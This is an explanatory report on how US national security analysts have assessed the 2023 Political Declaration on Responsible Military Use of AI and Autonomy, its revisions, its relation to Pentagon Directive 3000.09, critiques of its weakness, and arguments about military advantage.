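# How US national security analysts have assessed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

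## What does the declaration say, and how is it tied to Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a voluntary statement of how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The US State Department launched it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate process that the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The revised text, released in November 2023, is two pages long and contains an introduction, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a paragraph of definitions.

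The declaration covers much more than weapons that pick their own targets, the main subject of public argument about military AI. In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the declaration's term "military AI capabilities" includes payroll, recruitment, promotion, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders as well as weapons.

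Several of the people who have publicly explained the declaration also worked on it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, joined the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) in April 2022 and led its policy work on emerging military technology. *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile published after he returned to teaching there, gives him sole credit for writing the declaration. This probably overstates his role, since Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks credit a number of civilian and military staff at the Departments of Defense and State, along with allies and partners. Steene was one of those staff, as a senior Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy. Jenks, a law professor who was then advising the US Army's senior lawyer, was not. Gregory Allen, who has written about Pentagon policy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington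 think tank, is a former DoD official. The drafters are the obvious people to ask what a clause means, but when they praise the declaration, they are praising their own work or that of close colleagues. The think tanks that publish such commentary are not taking a position by doing so.

### What endorsement means, and who has endorsed

A government that endorses the declaration promises to carry out its measures, to state publicly that it is committed to the declaration, and to release "appropriate information" about how it is carrying out the measures. It also promises to keep talking to the other endorsers and to promote the measures elsewhere. These promises are political and create no new legal duty. The text provides for no inspections, and each state decides what information is appropriate.

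Although the declaration is non-binding, some of its content is already binding on states under existing law. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, raised this point in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI*, within days of the declaration's launch. He quoted Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, who worried that governments would read "non-binding" too broadly. Schmitt pointed out that the law already requires states to review new weapons, and requires commanders to have a fair idea of how a destructive AI system will behave before they bring it into battle.

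The United States was the only endorser at first. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reports that Washington had still announced no endorsing states by 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32, by Steene and Jenks's count. Other accounts of the announcement give 31, most likely because they leave out the United States. By mid-November the State Department's figure was 47, according to *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service.

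The same ambiguity arose in January 2024, when Allen interviewed Horowitz for CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Allen referred to 47 "other countries", and Horowitz corrected the number to 51, including the United States. As of 27 November 2024, the State Department listed 58 countries, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine but not China or Russia.

### The two versions compared

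The February 2023 text had twelve "best practices" and the November text has ten measures. The later text drops a clause on nuclear weapons and moves a clause on further talks into the list of commitments. It keeps the other ten clauses in a new order, nearly all with different wording.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 4: adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible AI | A: ensure that armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
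| Legality | 1: "effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that forces use AI only in lawful ways | B: "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; also consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| Senior oversight | 3: senior officials oversee "all" high-consequence capabilities | C: senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee high-consequence capabilities |
| Bias | 6: "deliberate steps" against unintended bias | D: "proactive steps" against unintended bias |
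| Care | 5: appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: appropriate care |
| Auditing | 7: auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | F: the same items, transparent to and auditable by a state's own defence personnel |
| Training | 8: users and approvers understand what a system can and cannot do | G: the same, and training also reduces automation bias |
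| Defined uses | 9: explicit, well-defined uses | H: identical wording |
| Testing | 10: rigorous testing throughout a system's life; a monitoring process for self-learning systems | I: the same testing; monitoring becomes one possible way to check self-learning systems |
| Switching off | 11: build systems with the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate | J: "appropriate safeguards", with those abilities as examples |
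| Nuclear weapons | 2: human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No equivalent |
| Further talks | 12: continued discussions, including on exports of military AI | Now among the commitments, without the reference to exports |

Two of the additions are substantive. Under measure B, states should now consider how AI could help them apply international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict) and protect civilians. Steene and Jenks read this as going beyond what the law already requires. Measure G adds a reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The proposed remedy is training, on the theory that an operator who knows where a system fails is less likely to approve its output by reflex.

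Most of the other changes loosen the text. The clearest loss is the nuclear clause. Analysts have debated its removal, though Horowitz told Allen that the United States keeps a commitment to human involvement in its own nuclear policy. The loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to assess. The phrase came from the Pentagon's rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has never been clearly defined there. Its removal therefore took away a well-known phrase more than a measurable duty. Measure G keeps some of the idea, since it says that people who use or approve AI should be able to make "context-informed judgments".

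The change on switching systems off matters more in practice. Under the February text, states should design military AI so that people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Under measure J of the November text, they should put suitable safeguards in place, such as the ability to deactivate a system. Steene and Jenks defend the flexible standard because grave possible consequences call for stringent safeguards and minor ones do not. Their argument has some merit, since measure J applies to personnel software as well as missiles. But critics could have checked a weapon for the specific feature in the February text, while the November wording lets a government argue that some other safeguard was good enough.

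The commitment on publication changed in a similar way. Under the February version, states were to publish their principles for military AI. Measure A does not require this, and the nearest substitute is the commitment to release appropriate information about implementation. Measure F gained the word "transparent", but Steene and Jenks make clear that this transparency is internal, so it does not entitle anyone outside a state's defence establishment to see how a system works.

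A smaller change was to the definitions. In February, the examples of what AI does ended with "taking action", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. In November, the last example was "generating recommendations". The new text still covers autonomous physical systems, so the scope probably did not shrink, but the emphasis moved towards software that advises people.

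The November revision kept the commitment to further talks, although Michael Depp, an analyst who has written on the declaration, stated that it had been dropped. Endorsing states still undertake to "pursue continued discussions" among themselves, but the clause is easy to miss because it no longer appears among the measures. If anything, the wording is firmer, since it now says endorsers "will" do this, where the February version said states "should". The drafters did remove the line about discussing how the practices apply to exports of military AI.

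The text may have softened because other governments asked for looser wording during negotiations. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the United States having no announced partners before the revision and more than thirty when it appeared. Steene and Jenks do not identify who wanted which change.

### Directive 3000.09

Three weeks before the launch in The Hague, the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Joe Biden, signed the new version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, called it the first major update since 2012. Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters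 that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The first step under the directive is to decide whether a weapon is an autonomous weapon system, a category that receives special scrutiny. Such a system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on what the operator still has to do, not on the machine's shape or whether it uses AI. A fairly simple system can therefore qualify without any machine learning. An AI tool that only recommends targets to an operator may fall outside the definition, even if it is sophisticated.

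A system that meets the definition needs senior review unless it belongs to an exempt category. The Pentagon carries out this review twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field the weapon. Horowitz told Allen that the approvers are multiple under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. Horowitz called the senior review, which is in addition to the legal review, testing and evaluation that any American weapon goes through, a "huge bureaucratic lift".

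Horowitz gave the example of an exempt system that protects a US base against many missiles arriving at once, when a human could not approve each shot in time. Cyber weapons are exempt too, as Allen noted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written in 2022 while the update was in preparation. For weapons that do need review, the deputy secretary can waive most parts of it "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, in a provision that AGORA catalogues as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

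The directive does not ban any weapon. Allen wrote his 2022 paper largely to make this point. He noted that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, and that the phrase appears nowhere in DoD policy. Lawfare, a national security law site, described the belief in a ban as widespread inside and outside the Pentagon. Horowitz said the same confusion was the main reason for the directive's 2023 rewrite. He told Allen that outsiders suspected the department of "building killer robots in the basement", while some of its own staff thought the policy forbade them to build autonomous weapons at all.

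Outsiders can describe the review procedure in some detail, but they have almost no record of its results, so it is hard to tell how demanding the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or officials had waived the requirement for those that did. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how the department was applying the new rules but did not learn which weapons, if any, had been reviewed.

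### How the directive maps on to the declaration

In the CSIS interview, Allen suggested to Horowitz that the "ideas and logic" of the directive were now also reflected in US foreign policy through the declaration. Horowitz agreed that there was a "through line" from Pentagon policy to the diplomacy, and said that DoD policy sets out good-governance measures like the declaration's in far greater detail.

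The declaration matches the directive most closely in measure C, which covers oversight by senior officials. Steene and Jenks cite the directive's two senior reviews as an example of what this measure means. They add that measure C covers only development and deployment. The measures on legality, care and training cover how forces then use a system. The directive also has a counterpart to the measure on care. According to the Pentagon announcement reprinted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

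The directive is still much more precise than Measure C. It specifies which officials must sign off on a programme and at what stage, and a programme without those signatures should stop unless it has an exemption or a waiver. Measure C does not define a "high-consequence" application or specify how senior the officials must be or at what points they must act. It is also broader than the directive's senior review, because it covers high-consequence AI that is not a weapon, such as software that shapes a commander's decisions.

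The directive is not the declaration's only source. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the ethical principles for AI that DoD adopted in 2020, and note that NATO has a very similar one. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* treats the whole declaration as an international version of Pentagon and NATO texts on "responsible AI", an approach that aims to make military AI safer to use rather than to prohibit it. Allen's remark is accurate for senior oversight and for the general stance that autonomous weapons are permissible under extra scrutiny, but much of the rest draws on other texts as well as the directive.

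### Where the directive stands in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary (whom the administration has called the secretary of war since DoD took "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The stated aims were to keep up with fast-changing AI and to respect the chain of command, within a wider policy of adopting AI faster.

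A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a hurried revision (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted the letter at length.

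Other commentators focused on how the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing terms. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, wanted the category to include software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones, arguing that this software may soon decide whether to strike. Their change would bring more of what the declaration calls military AI capabilities under the directive.

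The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version by early December. The latest known text is therefore still the January 2023 directive, which requires senior reviews. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write those reviews into law. Lighter reviews would not necessarily conflict with the declaration, because measure C sets no minimum for what senior oversight must involve.

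## Why do most of these analysts think a non-binding declaration is worth having?

Lauren Kahn, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre all welcomed the declaration as a way to build norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave. Kahn is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Depp and Scharre were at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, when they commented. All three expect the declaration to work slowly, by changing what armed forces regard as normal practice, and none of them thinks it can force a government to do anything.

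*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) summarises political scientists' standard account of how norms take hold. A few governments propose a norm and promote it. Once enough important states accept it, others find it more attractive to follow. Eventually officials come to see the norm as part of their own values and interests, and they act on it routinely. With 58 endorsers by late 2024, the declaration had clearly got past the proposal stage. It is much harder to tell whether the declaration has changed any ministry's routines.

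### Kahn's case: a gap in the rules

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, argued that earlier agreements did not cover most military AI. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, but these weapons account for only a fraction of military AI use. The Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, applied only to commercial AI. The "Call to Action" from the first REAIM summit addressed military AI in general, but Kahn found few substantial measures in it.

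Kahn thinks this gap is dangerous because AI systems are often brittle. A system can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in conditions its training data did not cover. If a drone strays or a strike goes wrong, an adversary may not be able to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and may retaliate. The declaration's measures on testing, training and safeguards are meant to make such failures rarer, in planning and intelligence software as well as in weapons.

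As Kahn wrote, the declaration covers all military uses with "no carve-outs or exclusions", but it does not cover all users. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at the law and security site Just Security, noted in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024) that endorsers promise only that their "military organizations" will adopt the principles. Rosen explained that a civilian intelligence agency such as the CIA therefore has no obligation under the declaration, even if it uses AI to pick targets for a military strike. She still called the declaration an important step and wanted governments to widen it.

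### The Cold War comparison

Kahn classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding, and cites four Cold War precedents. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The two governments later set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave their navies rules for operating close to each other, and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act provided for advance notice of major troop manoeuvres. Kahn argues that each measure dealt with one source of misunderstanding and that they reinforced one another. She expects the declaration to need similar measures alongside it, and calls it a first step that must not be the only one.

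The comparison makes the declaration look stronger than it is. The hotline and the naval agreement were reciprocal deals between rivals, and both Cold War blocs signed the Helsinki Final Act. Each side got something from its adversary, such as a warning before an exercise. The declaration gives Washington promises mainly from friendly governments, and China and Russia, the main US rivals, have not endorsed it. Open Skies is also an awkward precedent because Moscow rejected Eisenhower's proposal and a treaty followed only in 1992. The Cold War measures dealt largely with conduct the other side could observe, such as whether a Soviet destroyer kept its distance, whereas outsiders cannot see how thoroughly an army has tested its software.

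The Helsinki Final Act was not legally binding either, so the declaration's lack of legal force is not what weakens the analogy. Part of Kahn's argument also holds without the rivals' endorsement. She says that confidence-building measures can reduce risk by clarifying intentions and by encouraging states to field reliable systems. Clarifying intentions works only if an adversary is listening and believes what it hears. But a well-tested American drone is less likely to stray towards a Chinese ship whether or not China has endorsed the declaration. The declaration is therefore easier to defend as a safety standard among its endorsers than as a successor to the hotline.

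### Depp's case: agree first, tighten later

In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) conceded that most of the declaration's practices were broadly worded, but he saw this as a strength because many countries could easily accept them. He argued that a norm with wide support could then become the model for a treaty, and that in the meantime governments could adapt it to new technology faster than they could amend a treaty.

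The record partly supports the claim about speed. The United States and its partners rewrote the declaration in about nine months, while the CCW experts had still not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is after more than a decade (Palayer and Bruun 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). But the United States and its partners moved quickly in part by loosening the text, and there is no sign yet that the declaration will become a treaty.

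Broad wording also has a drawback, which Depp identified a year later. Depp (2024) wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior, it is simply writing down an existing norm". More than half of the endorsers at that point were European. Many belonged to NATO, which had its own principles for responsible AI, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the declaration changed anyone's mind.

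Depp proposed recruiting undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He gave priority to the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems, and to Norway, a NATO ally that had not yet endorsed the declaration. He reasoned that a government that thinks a system is unsafe may refuse to let its forces operate alongside it. The list of endorsers, which by then included Malawi and Libya, supports the claim that the norm was spreading. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because such states probably have little military AI to restrain. The most telling endorsement would come from a country with substantial military AI and no comparable policy of its own.

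Scharre made a narrower claim. On 1 November 2023, the day of the Harris announcement, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution calling for a report on autonomous weapons. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), published in WIRED, quotes Scharre as saying that the declaration and the vote together marked "a pretty significant change in the debate". Scharre was not a detached observer of American policy, having led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, but his remark about the debate is sound. Palayer and Bruun also date the widening of the discussion, from autonomous weapons to uses such as targeting and intelligence analysis, to 2023. The REAIM summits also helped widen it, so the declaration accounts for only part of the change.

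### The charge that it is too weak

Arms control and human rights groups objected on the day of the launch. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), senior fellow Michael Klare praised the principles as comprehensive but warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

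The declaration's defenders accept that nobody can enforce it, but they usually reply that an enforceable treaty was not available. In written answers to Breaking Defense, the State Department (2023) said that treaty negotiations would probably fail because governments in the CCW talks still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. Depp also described the talks as stalled, but he named the United States, Russia and China among the states that had obstructed them. The reply is therefore weak coming from Washington, which helped to make a treaty unavailable, but more reasonable coming from an analyst who has to take American opposition as given.

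A treaty would have some of the same problems, which is a better answer to Klare. Sweijs and Romansky argue that an effective norm must be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. The broad wording Depp describes makes the declaration easier to adopt but harder to verify. Military AI is hard to verify under any rules, though, because a weapon can look the same with or without AI and can switch between the two modes. Sweijs and Romansky do not think verification is hopeless, and they suggest inspections, technical protocols and open-source reporting. The declaration provides for none of these, so Klare is right that a government could endorse it for the sake of its reputation without changing what it does.

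Human Rights Watch wanted Washington to negotiate new law instead. Its arms advocacy director, Mary Wareham, wrote that this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations", as Gizmodo reported. The organisation also challenged the United States to define "appropriate" levels of human judgment, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). The November revision dropped that phrase. A January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently also dropped it as a requirement for operators of autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

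Kahn replied in the WIRED article that talks on autonomous weapons matter but had become "bogged down", while armed forces were adopting AI for many other purposes. The proposed treaty would not cover most of those uses, so a state could sensibly support both the treaty and the declaration. Kahn's point is a good reason to have the declaration, but it does little to justify refusing to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) still called for a legally binding instrument. The CCW experts were due to report in 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument, but Palayer and Bruun note that the experts' mandate leaves its legal nature open.

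The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, made the most specific complaint. At the UN, the United States and five allies had already proposed that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The declaration did neither, so the campaign's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) called it a "significant step backwards" from the earlier US position.

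The State Department answered that the declaration complemented the UN talks and that the United States would keep promoting the joint proposal there. Depp added that a normative framework does not rule out a later treaty. These replies answer the charge of backsliding, since Washington had not withdrawn its proposal, but they do not quite settle whether a non-binding text reduces the pressure for a binding one. Austria's conduct suggests that it need not, since Austria sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and hosted a large conference on regulating them in April 2024, but also endorsed the declaration and agreed to lead one of its working groups.

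### The lost nuclear clause

The deleted clause called for human control in both "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis a leader would rely on. The wording closely followed the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. Depp expected other governments to accept the clause fairly easily, since no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches.

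They did not accept it. Depp wrote in 2024 that many of the states negotiating the revision were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Palayer and Bruun give the same explanation in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but their source is Depp. The explanation is plausible, because three states that endorsed the revised text, Austria, New Zealand and San Marino, belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A government that considers these weapons unacceptable under anyone's control has a reason to avoid a text on how to control them.

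The objection was overcome elsewhere, however. The blueprint that 63 countries adopted at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, included a statement on the importance of human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

Removing the nuclear commitment from the declaration probably weakened direct restraint only slightly, because Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment in a joint statement and most other endorsers have no nuclear weapons. Depp acknowledged that American policy would hardly change, but he still wanted more nuclear-armed countries to make the commitment. He proposed raising it at the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, where he expected Russia to resist. If Russia and China refused, the three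 Western powers could seek support from other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and use that support to press the two countries. He also wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to join the Western statement or issue policies of their own. Israel later endorsed the declaration, but by then it no longer mentioned nuclear weapons.

Kahn likewise wanted a separate agreement among nuclear powers, and thought it "could be an easy win" because the three Western ones already kept humans involved. An agreement among those three would be easy, but it would have the problem Depp warned about, with like-minded states recording what they already do. Bringing in China and Russia would be harder and more useful, and Washington and Beijing later took up the question between themselves.

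### What endorsing states have done

The declaration sets no common format or deadline for the information that endorsers promise to release about their progress. The State Department said in March 2023 that the United States had already published policies describing how it was implementing the practices. It had, but many of those are older than the declaration, so they cannot show that the declaration changed anything. Better evidence would be a country that had no such policy in 2023, adopted one afterwards and cited the declaration as a reason.

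The fullest public record is of a meeting of endorsing states at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) by CISSM, the university research centre that co-hosted it. Forty-six of the governments were endorsers and 14 were observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). One more country endorsed the declaration during the meeting, bringing the total number of endorsers to 54.

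The delegates formed three working groups, which between them took on every measure except A, the general promise to adopt the principles.

| Working group | Led by | Subjects | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards | H, I, J |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, auditing, training | E, F, G |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight, bias | B, C, D |

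Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper", and the meeting did include practical work. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials applying the department's AI principles. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were developing policies to implement the declaration's measures. These briefings are the best public evidence that the declaration has had an effect, but the evidence is modest, because the Netherlands and South Korea were also running the REAIM summits and might well have done the same work anyway.

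Nobody had yet settled how to measure progress. Two months before the meeting, Kahn had asked for a way to do this. Days after the meeting, Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, was still asking how governments could turn principles into tests and metrics that would demonstrate compliance. Rosen wrote in August that discussions had so far left out capacity building, which means helping less experienced armed forces meet the standards. In October, UN Web TV's notice for an event on the declaration listed capacity building among its activities, along with expert exchanges and sharing best practices, but gave no results.

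Some of this silence is deliberate. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official responsible for arms control, valued the process as a place where governments could discuss their difficulties, which they did behind closed doors. Officials may well speak more frankly in private, but this leaves outsiders little to assess. The accounts by CISSM, Breaking Defense and SIPRI do not identify any weapon that an endorser modified, or any national policy that it adopted, because of the declaration.

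Public evidence of activity under the declaration then becomes scarce. Officials had planned a second plenary for 2025, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe no such meeting in their review of that year's diplomacy on military AI in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. Horowitz had helped write the declaration and Kahn had been one of its strongest supporters, so neither had any obvious reason to understate its activity. In July 2026, the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, reported that the United States and its allies still had no shared baseline standard for using AI in targeting.

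## Does the declaration cost the United States military advantage?

Lauren Kahn and Michael Depp hope that voluntary standards for military AI will gradually become what every government expects. Charles Dunlap, the retired Air Force lawyer, saw a danger in that process, arguing in his Duke University blog post that limits adopted as policy could hold American commanders back in a major war.

### Dunlap's argument

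For twenty years US forces mostly fought insurgents and terrorists under rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) that, for policy reasons, were stricter than the law required. Dunlap assumes that AI weapons would matter most in a large war against a ruthless enemy that also has them. In his view, US forces could accept such restraint against a low-tech insurgency, but keeping it in a large war could be "a formula for catastrophic defeat".

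Dunlap based this argument on a 2021 article by two Army officers, Lieutenant General Chuck Pede and Colonel Peter Hayden. They wrote that the counterterrorism years had taught commanders, soldiers and the public to expect tightly limited, surgical force in any war, and that critics had come to treat the use of "smart bombs" as a legal requirement, which it is not. Dunlap acknowledged that Pede and Hayden were not writing about AI, but the declaration could plausibly have a similar effect. If the Pentagon tests its AI to a high standard as a matter of policy and its allies get used to this, a commander who needs to field a less tested system in an emergency may find that others regard it as a breach, although no law forbids it.

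Dunlap therefore wanted the United States to follow existing law strictly and to be very wary of adding limits specific to AI, because an enemy that ignored them would gain an advantage. He argued that lawyers should first apply current law to the facts about AI, and that governments should try new rules only if that demonstrably fails. He thought a treaty on AI weapons would be one of the most unwise approaches, because the weapons could help protect civilians if used properly, and because banning one technology encourages scientists to develop another that is lawful and just as deadly.

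Dunlap still called the declaration "a useful starting point" and an admirable step towards pre-empting regulation that would not serve American interests. He warned that neglect would "neuter the effort".

Dunlap also did not say which of the twelve original practices would hamper a commander. His specific complaints concerned drafting and legal interpretation. He thought the nuclear clause might imply that human control was unnecessary for everything else. He also noted that the United States interprets parts of international law differently from many of its allies. For example, the United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force, while most states think the force must first amount to an "armed attack". Dunlap wanted officials to check the declaration for places where such differences could cause friction. On the law of armed conflict, the February text already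 gave some protection because it referred to states' "respective obligations", so a government could endorse it without taking on obligations from treaties it had not joined.

Michael Schmitt worried that governments would take "non-binding" to cover duties the law already imposes, though he otherwise thought the declaration described appropriate behaviour accurately. He saw the same problem in the UN's voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and recommended a caveat that some states had already used there, that a listed practice may also be binding law. Dunlap had nearly the opposite concern, that policy would harden into something like law. Both men wanted Washington to say which items were law and which were only policy, and doing so would ease both problems.

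### Do safer weapons simply work better?

Depp replied to Dunlap in April 2023 that the argument about hobbled commanders was in fact a strong case for the declaration. He argued that a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is useless, so the practices that make AI safe also make it effective. He added that developers have to build in such norms from the beginning, and that a public commitment keeps them from becoming an afterthought. The point about starting early is especially persuasive for auditing, since a contractor that kept no record of its training data may be unable to reconstruct one years later.

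Michael Horowitz made much the same point in his CSIS interview, saying that a weapon that is not safe and predictable "doesn't work" and that commanders will not trust it. He was defending the extra reviews in Directive 3000.09, but the same reasoning applies to the declaration.

Both replies are good answers to a complaint about testing. A drone that attacks friendly troops is a liability, and an enemy that skips testing will have more drones like that. But Depp quoted only the first half of Dunlap's warning. The second half concerned an adversary "not burdened by self-imposed limits", which raises the question of whether that adversary would gain the capability first.

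Reliability is also a matter of degree. In the same interview, Horowitz described Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months. A commander facing an invasion might sensibly prefer a thousand mediocre drones now to a hundred excellent ones next year. A weapon can also serve its user well while harming other people. If it destroys nine enemy vehicles and one ambulance, it has arguably worked in the narrow military sense. The reasons to prevent the strike on the ambulance are legal and moral, so an argument based on military effectiveness does not cover them.

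In a 1999 monograph that he quoted in the post, Dunlap had already warned that countries with looser procurement rules could field new weapons before the United States had finished buying obsolete ones. The Pentagon's current leadership also fears moving too slowly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department has also resisted suppliers' attempts to set limits beyond those in law. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the department cut off the AI company Anthropic, which had demanded that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous targeting or for spying on Americans. The department insisted on access for "all lawful purposes", which is close to Dunlap's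 own standard.

Neither reply addresses lost options either, meaning weapons that policy rules out even though they are reliable. The better defence is the declaration's text, which prohibits no conventional weapon. American forces have also not visibly held back since the United States endorsed it. Responsible Statecraft reports that they used AI-powered targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Nobody knows how fast the Pentagon would have moved without the declaration, so this does not prove that there has been no loss of military advantage, but it makes a large loss unlikely so far.

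### A munition that loses its radio link

Suppose the Army wants a small drone with a warhead that circles over a battlefield. Normally an operator picks the target over a radio link, but if the enemy jams the link, the drone searches for armoured vehicles and attacks one by itself. Gregory Allen said in the CSIS interview that once the link is gone, the weapon is either useless or autonomous. Horowitz agreed, and cited the jamming in Ukraine as a reason to want autonomy.

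Jamming creates a need for autonomy, but it also creates a risk that the Pentagon's rules are supposed to control. When the Pentagon issued its original directive in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the directive listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

The drone seems to meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, though the classification may not be so simple in practice. Tan observes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous purely because of the doctrine for using them. If the Army does treat the drone as autonomous, the comparison looks roughly like this:

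| Subject | What the declaration asks for | What US law or policy already requires | What is left as an added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Steps to ensure lawful use | A legal review of any new weapon | None |
| Senior oversight | Oversight of development and deployment | Senior review, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | None |
| Testing | Rigorous testing for defined uses, which here include flying without a link | Extensive testing of every weapon, including its resistance to enemy manipulation | Little or none |
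| Training | Users and approvers understand the drone's limits | Commanders must understand how it is likely to behave | Perhaps a wider group to train |
| Switching off | Suitable safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Limits on the area of use, and a means of termination | Very little under the November text |

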